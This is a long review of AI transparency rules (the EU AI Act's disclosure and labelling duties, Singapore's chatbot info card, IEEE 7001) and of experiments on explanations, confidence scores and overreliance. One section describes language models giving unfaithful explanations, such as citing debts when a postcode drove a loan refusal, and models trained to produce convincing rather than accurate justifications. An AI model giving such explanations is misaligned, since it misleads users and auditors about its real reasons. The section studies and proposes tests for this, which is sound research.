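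A company can omit the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases with almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, commenting on the guidance, warned that small companies without legal staff would struggle to turn the idea of an "average consumer" into design decisions. The decision is easier for a chatbot open to everyone, which needs a notice because children and people who know little about AI may use it.

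Many intelligent systems fall outside Article 50(1) because they do not have a two-way exchange with a person. The Commission's examples include recommenders, spam filters and route planners that answer a single request. The duty also does not apply when a customer service worker uses AI to draft replies, then reviews and sends them. Simple automatic replies that follow fixed rules are also exempt, so whether the duty would cover a bot like Aer Lingus's depends on how its developers built it. If the duty did apply, the bot would have to tell customers that it was a bot without waiting for them to ask.

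AI agents have an additional duty under the guidelines. An agent that books a table or negotiates a contract should disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Its provider may not know when it will contact a person, so the provider should design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

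One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Reminders are likely to be necessary where people could easily be misled or become attached, such as with health advice or AI companions. The provider still has to decide how often to repeat them. Too many can cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time.

The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. The notice can correct a false belief about who is replying. For example, it may stop a customer from assuming that a member of staff has approved a refund. But like the general warning in the invented example at the start, it appears with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users tell them apart.

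### Marking and labelling content

Article 50(2) requires a mark that software can read, such as a watermark or information stored in the file. The provider must also offer a detector that gives results people can understand. The Act does not require a visible label on every AI image or paragraph, so people who don't use the detector may not learn that AI made the content. Source code and very short outputs need no mark.

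The marking must be effective, interoperable, reliable and robust, as far as technically feasible. Reliability means identifying AI content correctly under normal conditions, while robustness means still doing so after someone has edited the content or tried to remove the mark. An auditor could test both by running the detector on human and AI images, then again after cropping and compressing them. The lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons called the obligation "inherently theoretical for now", since no single technique works reliably for every kind of content. The duty can still have an effect, because providers can combine techniques, but the absence of a mark is not proof that a human made something.

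Article 50(4) requires labels that people can perceive without tools, but only from deployers. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media is exempt, although the provider of the software must still mark the file. A platform that only hosts the deepfake has no duty under Article 50, though the European Commission encourages it to preserve existing marks and labels.

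The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets two conditions for the text exemption. First, a human with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, or an editor must have real authority to change or reject it. Correcting the spelling does not meet this condition. Second, someone must take legal responsibility for publication. The finished article does not show whether these conditions were met, so an inspector would need the publisher's records.

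The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with Articles 50(2) and 50(4). It includes an optional EU icon in three variants. For audio, the code allows spoken disclaimers (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign must justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information. The code does not cover the duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot.

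National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### What deployers of high-risk systems must learn

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. These must cover the system's intended purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, measures for human oversight and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

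A deployer can interpret an output without having an interpretable model. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 publications related to the AI Act, describes interpretability as a person's ability to assign meaning to a system's outputs. A loan officer who knows that a score of 620 corresponds to an 8% risk of default meets that standard, even if nobody can follow how the network calculated the score. The officer might still not know why a particular applicant scored 620.

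The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explainability techniques to several parts of Article 13, including those on explaining outputs. But the Act requires information about a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", which gives providers of opaque systems some discretion. An auditor can easily confirm that the instructions contain an accuracy figure, but would have to test the system on local data to find out whether the figure holds for the bank's own customers.

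### Singapore's chatbot info card

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its voluntary *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* in July 2026. They cover only chatbots offered to customers or the public. Under the guidelines, the deployer should publish a "chatbot info card" that gives users the essential facts in one place. IMDA based the card's four fields on interviews with local chatbot users. The entries in the third column of the table are invented.

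| Field | What it covers | An entry users can act on | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot can be used for | Abilities, limitations, age limits and prohibited uses | "Answers questions about baggage rules. Cannot give legal advice." | Ask it for legal advice |
| How reliable and safe it is | Risks, safeguards, evidence that they work, and precautions | "Can get fares wrong. Check the booking page before you pay." | Ask about fares and compare the answers |
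| How it uses and protects data | What it collects, who has access, use in training, and user controls | "We train on your chats unless you turn this off in Settings." | Look for the setting and read the privacy policy |
| How to report issues | Contact details, what to report and what happens next | "Report a harmful answer here. We reply within five days." | Send a report and time the reply |

Each field should contain at least one substantive disclosure, which IMDA defines as a concrete, specific statement that users can act on. "We take safety seriously" does not meet this definition. It would probably pass a readability index such as Flesch-Kincaid, which IMDA also suggests using, but the index measures only word and sentence length, so it cannot show whether a card is informative.

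IMDA also says that the chatbot should show a short safety statement and a link to the card at first use, and that users should be able to reach the card from within the chatbot afterwards. Deployers should publish the card by launch, even for a trial version, and update it when a change meaningfully affects users. For example, switching to a model that answers safety questions very differently might require an update, but changing the colour scheme would not. IMDA suggests putting a date and version number on the card, which would help users tell if it is out of date.

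The reliability field is the weakest. Deployers may describe how effective their safeguards are without publishing any scores. A chatbot that is wrong in 1% of answers and one that is wrong in 20% could both display the warning "This chatbot can make mistakes, so check important answers". Users could then compare the companies' data practices but not how often their products fail, which designers should make clear under Microsoft's rule G2. IMDA's flexibility is reasonable, since an error rate depends on what people ask and many deployers build on models they did not test themselves. A deployer could still publish results for its chatbot's most common tasks.

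Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that the minister responsible compared the card to a medicine label at the launch. Google, Meta and several Singaporean companies said they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the following year, which is a weaker commitment than publishing a card. In September, a member of parliament asked whether the government would make disclosure mandatory for sensitive uses. The ministry's written answer (MDDI, 2026) made no commitment either way and listed factors the ministry would consider, such as the nature of the harm and how well existing measures work.

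### Standards that grade and classify transparency

The AI Act and the info card mostly set minimum requirements. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, instead grades how transparent a system is. The standard covers software such as chatbots as well as robots and self-driving vehicles. Winfield and colleagues, who worked on it, describe its approach in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021).

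The standard has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. The user gets a manual with the general principles of operation and examples of expected behaviour.
2. The user can rehearse with the system through interactive training.
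3. The user can ask why the system has just done something and get a short, immediate explanation.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

The scale for accident investigators mainly covers what the system records. A care robot could therefore reach level 3 for its user, by explaining why it stopped in the hall, but only level 0 for an investigator, because it deletes its records every night. A buyer or regulator can specify the levels a system needs before anyone builds it, and an assessor can later check whether it has the required features.

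This makes IEEE 7001 far easier to test than a general demand for transparency, but a higher level is not necessarily better for users. The two RoboLeader displays that gave reasons would probably have met much the same level, even though they affected overreliance very differently. Under the standard, explanations should be honest, so an assessor should also test whether they are true. If the robot's explanation is that it stopped because of a chair, the assessor can move the chair and see whether the robot starts moving again.

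ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025 by two international standards bodies, is a shared taxonomy that lists and defines the information people might need about an AI system. It groups this information by the context of use, the system, the model and the datasets. Separating the system from the model is useful because two chatbots may run on the same model but have different filters, instructions and access to customer data. Facts about the model would then do little to explain how the chatbots differ.

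A provider could use the taxonomy to organise what it tells deployers, and a deployer could use it to see which facts are missing. The taxonomy does not rate transparency or set a minimum standard for it. Someone still has to decide which items each audience needs, as the definition from Hayes and colleagues would require.

### What a label can settle

Suppose someone applies for a loan through a bank's chatbot, and the bank uses scoring software to help decide. The questions below need quite different answers.

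| Question | Relevant rule | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Am I talking to a person? | Article 50(1) | A fixed notice |
| Does the bank keep my messages? | Singapore's info card | Fixed text, updated when practices change |
| Did AI help to decide on my loan? | Article 26 of the AI Act | A notice to each applicant |
| How accurate is the scoring software? (asked by the bank) | Article 13 | Instructions with test results |
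| Why did the bank refuse me? | Article 86 of the AI Act | An explanation of this decision |

A company can write answers to the first four questions, but not the last, before it knows who will apply. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* describes Article 86 as requiring the deployer to explain, on request, what role AI played and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

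The bank can give a good answer only if it knows what determined the score. If the provider's instructions under Article 13 do not help it find out, the bank may only be able to repeat that the score was too low. The applicant would then have received a notice, a card and a letter without learning which fact to dispute.

### Standard labels and empty compliance

Standard labels save users from learning each company's wording. IMDA wants people to find the same core facts in the same place for every chatbot, so they can compare products. The European Commission expects shared symbols to reduce mental effort and make AI easier to recognise. Small companies also benefit, because they can adopt an accepted icon instead of paying a lawyer to approve their own.

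A company can display the correct label without changing what its users understand. It may prefer to label everything, since a missing label could lead to a fine and an unnecessary one carries little risk. If a news site puts the same AI icon on an article in which AI corrected a comma and on one that no human has read, readers can't tell the two apart, although Article 50(4) treats them differently. Standard wording does not prevent this, and readers may find the icon easier to ignore as it becomes familiar.

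Authorities could make empty compliance harder by testing how disclosures affect users, as well as checking what appears on the screen. The Commission's guidelines already treat a notice as unclear if people can easily miss it in normal use. An inspector could ask 100 people to use a chatbot for five minutes and then ask them who had been replying. If 30 thought it was a member of staff, the notice would have failed, however closely it followed the recommended wording. Testing whether an info card helps people reject wrong answers would be harder, because the inspector would need to know which answers were wrong and compare users who had and had not seen the card.

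## Experiments on explaining a system's outputs

Under Microsoft's guideline G11, designers should make clear why a system did what it did. Researchers have tested such explanations by measuring how much people trust the system, how well they understand it, whether they follow its outputs, and how often they reach the right answer. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, so a result for one is poor evidence about the others.

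### Kinds of explanation

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers present explanations. The table uses an invented loan refusal to illustrate three of the kinds the review describes, as well as the written reasons that language models produce.

| Kind | What the applicant gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | The inputs that affected the output most | "Two missed payments lowered your score the most." |
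| Example-based | A similar or typical case | "An earlier applicant with finances like yours did not repay." |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would alter the output | "With £2,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." |
| Written reasoning | A passage that argues for the output | "Your income is steady, but your debts have grown faster than it." |

Software can show any of these explanations automatically or only when the user asks. An explanation may be approximate. For example, LIME, a common feature-based method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case, and the two may not match exactly. A counterfactual is easier to verify, because anyone with access to the software can lower the debt figure and rerun the software.

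### How much detail people trust

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested three amounts of explanation on 103 people taking an online course. Each learner wrote an essay, graded it, and then received a grade based on other learners' marks, which software had adjusted for harsh, lenient or unreliable markers. One group saw only the grade. A second group also read how the software made its adjustments. A third group read this too, and saw the raw marks and how the software had changed them. Kizilcec then asked learners how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly, and averaged the answers into a trust score.

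| Average trust score (0 to 6) | Grade only | With procedure | With procedure and raw marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |

The amount of detail made no reliable difference to trust among learners who got roughly the grade they expected. Among those who got a lower grade than expected, explaining the procedure raised trust to the level of everyone else, but adding the raw marks lowered it again. Kizilcec suggests that the raw marks may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the bad result, and concludes that designers should aim for moderate transparency.

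This small experiment measured trust but did not check whether the grades deserved it. The most reassuring explanation mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have evaluated. It probably reassured them because it presented the adjustment as a way to make grades fair. Showing learners the raw marks lowered trust, even though the marks gave them the most information for disputing a grade.

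### Explanations with no content

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. In an older experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

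In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how explanations affect trust, using a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for their mother, who in the scenario dislikes salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones about calories and nutrition, and ten got explanations with almost no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

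On nearly every question about trust, people who got an explanation, whether real or empty, gave higher ratings than those who got none. Empty explanations did about as well as real ones on most questions, but not on the most direct one, which asked whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. The median answer to that question was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group that got an explanation chose it, and nobody in the group without one did.

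Groups of ten are too small to settle much, and the empty explanations contained some information. They told people that following the recommendation would give them the best result, which is a reason to choose the salad if it is true. Eiband and colleagues' advice for later experiments is still sound. Researchers should compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none, because otherwise they cannot tell whether people responded to its content.

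Explanations can also make people underrate a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people significantly underestimated the accuracy of image-classification software when its explanations made little sense to them. A model may classify images well by using patterns that no person would consider relevant, and an accurate explanation would make it look worse than it is.

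### What users want before and after they try it

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), Springer and Whittaker found that transparency made an emotion-detection system seem more accurate to some users and less accurate to others. They explored why in *Progressive Disclosure* (2018). They built the E-meter, which rates how positive a piece of writing is by adding up the effects of individual words. One version showed only a gauge. The other also coloured each word to show whether it made the rating more positive or more negative.

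In the first study, 74 people saw a demonstration of both versions and expected the coloured one to be slightly more accurate. Each then wrote about an emotional experience with each version. Afterwards, half preferred the gauge and half preferred the coloured words, and trust was about the same for both. Thirteen participants complained that the colours were distracting, although workload scores did not differ between the versions. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the gauge thought it took the whole passage into account, although it used the same word-by-word model as the coloured version. Others lost confidence because the colours exposed mistakes. One person had written "isolated" to express their most negative thought, and the E-meter marked the word as unimportant.

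These users may have been right to lose confidence, because the underlying model explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods and was off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A designer who relied only on users' preferences would see hiding such mistakes as an advantage of the gauge.

The second study, with 12 students, showed that correct details can also mislead. Several students objected that the E-meter treated "I" as slightly negative, although other research links frequent use of the word to low mood. Some expected the gauge to match the ratio of green to red words. One of them later noticed that a single strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

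Springer and Whittaker propose progressive disclosure, in which software explains more each time the user asks. The E-meter would at first show only the gauge. The first press of a button would add a sentence about how the software works, the second would highlight a few influential words, and further presses would reveal the rest. This would spare people details they don't want, but Springer and Whittaker did not test the full design. Its weakness is that users have little reason to press the button until they suspect a problem, and the gauge they see first is the same one that led some people to overrate the software.

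### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested separately how well people understood a model and how much they relied on it. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment. The shorter formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

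People who saw the short formula understood the model better, as they were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the longer model without seeing its formula. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. In the first experiment, people with the short formula also reported more confidence in the model, but their estimates did not reflect this.

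The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is far too much for a home with one bedroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though they could see its cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted them from how odd the apartment was, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the prediction more, and seeing the formula no longer made a reliable difference.

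In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. This time the visible formula did no measurable harm. The researchers also calculated weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice they receive:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

For example, someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The average weight of advice was about the same for the short visible formula and the long hidden one.

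Developers can still have good reason to show their formulas to some people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the odd apartments by looking at the formula and working out where it would fail. Seeing the model helped them because, unlike most participants, they were looking for mistakes and had time to find them.

### Whether explanations improve final decisions

Earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

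In such a task, people become more accurate if they simply agree with the AI more often. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people accept a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones. Then:

final accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

If an explanation raises both *r* and *w* by 10 percentage points, final accuracy changes by 10 × (2*a* − 1) points. This is a gain of 7.4 points if the AI is right 87% of the time, and no gain if it is right half the time. In both cases, people have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

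Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When the AI showed people its recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. When it also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, they were right 88% of the time.

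Explanations, even those written by a person, did not reliably improve on showing the AI's confidence alone in any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But with the book reviews, the same kind of explanation seemed to help people when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews, which may have taught them to be careful.

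The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not reliably improve. Doubting the AI was not enough, because someone who rejects a wrong answer to a law question with four options still has to find the right one among the other three.

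### Making people think before they see advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people usually avoid the effort of judging each explanation on its merits and instead form a general view of how competent the AI is. In their experiment, 199 people tried to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by stating how much carbohydrate it would cut and how similar it would taste.

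Some participants saw the suggestions and explanations immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions:

- They made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button.

These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing everything at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs, though they may need the help least.

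All three designs included explanations, so the experiment does not show that the explanations contributed. Participants may have read them more carefully, or may just have put more weight on their own judgement. The button is not a test of progressive disclosure either, because it hid the suggestion as well as the reason for it.

### Two managers and a sales forecast

Most of these experiments used online workers or students whose only stake in the outcome was a small payment or course credit. Vössing, Kühl and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Transparency for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, studied two restaurant managers at work. Software forecast each restaurant's hourly revenue, and the managers could change the forecasts before they planned shifts. After three ordinary weeks, one manager got a panel showing the weather, past revenue and holidays that the software had used. The other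 got a list of local events that it had not used. The researchers then recorded another three weeks.

| | Inputs panel: before | Inputs panel: after | Events list: before | Events list: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the manager changed | 35% | 63% | 53% | 51% |
| Rated competence of the software (of 7) | 3.8 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Rated reliability of the software (of 7) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
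| Error of the software's forecast | 0.524 | 0.569 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Error after the manager's changes | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.378 | 0.417 |

An error of 1 would be as bad as reusing the previous week's revenue. The manager with the inputs panel came to trust the software more but overrode it much more often, so a trust questionnaire would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Both managers' changes made the forecasts slightly worse before the new displays and slightly better afterwards. Vössing and colleagues attribute this to transparency. But the error remaining after the first manager's changes barely changed between the two periods, and the error remaining after the second manager's changes rose. The main difference is that the software's own forecasts were worse in the later weeks, which left more for the managers to correct. The study had only one manager per display and no random assignment,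 so it is weak evidence that either display improved decisions.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model usually justifies its answer without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these justifications affect users. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers attributed to a fictional AI system called Theta. The answers came from real AI products, but the researchers arranged for half to be wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

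The first two columns of the table give the results. The third gives the average accuracy over right and wrong answers. The last shows the final accuracy, calculated with the formula, for a system that is right 90% of the time, assuming people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Final accuracy (AI 50% right) | Projected accuracy (AI 90% right) |
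|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. If the system were much more accurate, above about 57%, then by the formula, adding an explanation would be better than giving sources alone, because people would accept more additional right answers than additional wrong ones. A designer who is more concerned about people accepting wrong answers, as in medicine, might still prefer sources alone.

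Kim and colleagues used unusually hard questions, keeping only those that fewer than half of a separate group had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore often seemed more plausible than the right ones, which is why people who saw only an answer agreed with more wrong ones than right ones. The rates would probably differ for everyday questions.

Explanations also made people feel they had learned enough. Without sources, participants rated the justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Their confidence rose in both cases. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. An explanation of up to 180 words added only about two seconds to the average time spent on a right answer and ten on a wrong one. People may have skimmed it, or read it instead of thinking about the question themselves.

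Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. This suggests that contradictions make some people more careful, though they arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. People still accepted most of these answers, which is worrying because each explanation contained the facts that showed the answer to be wrong.

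### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that led the model to its answer. It can be true without being faithful. For example, a model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode and then write that their debts are too high. The applicant could check the debts, find that they are high, and never learn about the postcode.

Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found that language models' explanations are often unfaithful, and others in which models justified incorrect information. Their own materials also show how little a justification reveals about where an answer came from. They chose each answer themselves and then asked ChatGPT why it was correct, so its reasons could not have led to the choice. ChatGPT produced fluent reasons for right and wrong answers alike.

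Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine thought at least some of its responses showed fairly faithfully how it had reached the answer, especially when it cited sources or worked through a calculation step by step. Several participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea, and one said that ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find it useful. Kim and colleagues add that even developers find it extremely difficult to judge whether such explanations are faithful.

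Some models display reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, this reasoning can influence the answer, but it may still leave out something else that affected the answer. Researchers could test for this by adding a note to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and checking whether the model switches to B without mentioning the note in its reasoning. Theta's responses gave the answer first, so Kim and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about how displayed reasoning affects users.

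How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who asks about the population of Brazil can use any explanation whose facts they can check, even if the system didn't use those facts to produce its answer. A rejected loan applicant or an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know the real cause of the decision, so for them an unfaithful explanation may be worse than no explanation.

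### Why some explanations inform and others only persuade

The most plausible account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it makes an answer quicker to check. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. A wrong answer would waste 30 minutes, and a check would catch 80% of errors. Checking would then save an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 30, or 2.4 minutes, before subtracting the time the check takes. If checking means spending ten minutes working out the answer from scratch, the user will sensibly skip it. An explanation that cuts the check to one minute makes it worthwhile.

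The same explanation that makes mistakes easier to find can also make the user less likely to look for them. If it is so fluent that the user thinks the chance of error is only 2%, checking is worth less than half a minute of their time, so even the one-minute check no longer seems worth doing. This could explain why people accepted most of the self-contradictory answers even with the contrary facts in front of them.

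The account fits several other results. In the first RoboLeader experiment, a reason such as fog helped operators know which message to look for. The warning about bedrooms and bathrooms directed people to the one comparison that mattered, which the price formula alone did not. When the positive words in a beer review are highlighted, people still have to read the negative ones, and the highlighting may encourage them to stop early.

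Developers often train language models to produce responses that people rate highly. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and their participants rated good and bad justifications almost identically. Training on such ratings could therefore reward a convincing style whether or not the answer is right.

The account still needs a direct test. Bansal, Buçinca, Kim and their colleagues did not vary how long an explanation took to check while keeping everything else the same. They also did not test counterfactuals, which look promising because a user can sometimes verify one by changing a single input. A convincing experiment would give two groups equally fluent explanations, make them easy to check for only one group, and count how many wrong answers each group rejected.

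## Experiments on disclosing limits, confidence and sources

Disclosing a system's limits, unlike explaining it, is meant to tell people how much to rely on it. Microsoft's rule G2 and the reliability field on Singapore's info card both serve this purpose. Researchers have tested an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score beside each answer, links to sources, and a notice that AI helped. Most measured whether trust rose or fell, and fewer checked whether it became better calibrated to the system's actual reliability.

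### Warning people about errors in advance

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. They set its accuracy at 50% so that it would fall short of the roughly 75% that people in a pretest had expected. Before using it, participants saw one or more of three designs: a gauge showing that the assistant was 50% accurate, a few example sentences with the assistant's decisions, and a slider that made it highlight more or fewer sentences.

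The first study kept 116 of its 150 recruits after an attention check. People who saw the gauge expected the assistant's accuracy to be 11 to 12 percentage points lower than people who saw other designs did. The gauge brought their expectations closer to the truth, but their average was still above 50%, even though they had just read the correct figure. They may have combined that figure with what they already believed about such software.

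In the second study, 325 people dealt with 20 emails, using one of two versions of the assistant.

| | Highlights too much | Misses too much |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting requests found | 5 of 7 | 5 of 13 |
| Other emails wrongly highlighted | 8 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy as users rated it (each step is 10 percentage points) | 7.09 | 5.75 |
| Acceptance (of 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

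Users thought the first version was 13 percentage points more accurate than the second. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest this is because people can ignore a wrong highlight at a glance, but have to find a missed request and schedule the meeting by hand. People with the second version also had nearly twice as many requests to deal with, and had to schedule eight by hand instead of two, so the extra work may also explain some of their dissatisfaction.

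In either case, the accuracy figure did not reflect what mattered to users. A designer who followed G2 strictly would have displayed 50% for both versions. Accuracy is also a poor measure of usefulness, since an assistant that never highlighted anything would have been correct on 13 of the first group's 20 emails, or 65%.

The three designs raised acceptance of the version that missed too much from 4.56 to 5.23, but made no reliable difference to acceptance of the other version. People who saw the designs did the task no more accurately than those who didn't.

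### Confidence in single predictions

Users can't work out from an overall accuracy figure which outputs to doubt, but a confidence score for each output might help them. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), a study from IBM, tested whether people would use such scores. It asked 72 people to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on facts such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, saw information from an AI model, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

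Some participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example eight times out of ten, a figure the researchers had checked for accuracy. These participants switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the figures switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The same happened when participants had to decide whether to hand the case over before seeing the model's prediction.

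This is calibration, measured by what people did rather than what they said. But it did not make their final predictions reliably more accurate. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its low-confidence cases, and a person is right in 55% of them. Someone who sensibly doubts the model in these cases and follows their own judgement instead will be right five percentage points less often. When the model's confidence was very high, people seldom disagreed with it anyway, so the confidence score could prevent few mistakes.

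Good calibration therefore improves decisions only if the person knows something that the system does not. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the model and telling some participants that they had this extra fact. Telling them made no significant difference, but with only nine people in each of the eight conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

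Some people rely too little on an AI even when they know it is more accurate than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI was about as accurate on their questions as it had been before, they would have done far better by copying its answers. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

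### The two steps behind a confidence display

A confidence display can calibrate users' trust only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy and users read the display correctly. The table gives invented examples of a plant app that identifies 100 photos and shows the same confidence number each time.

| | First step fails | Second step fails | Both steps work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 90% | 70% | 70% |
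| Photos identified correctly | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| What the user takes the number to mean | Right nine times in ten | The app has already checked this | Right seven times in ten |
| Mistakes the user expects | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Mistakes the app makes | 30 | 30 | 30 |

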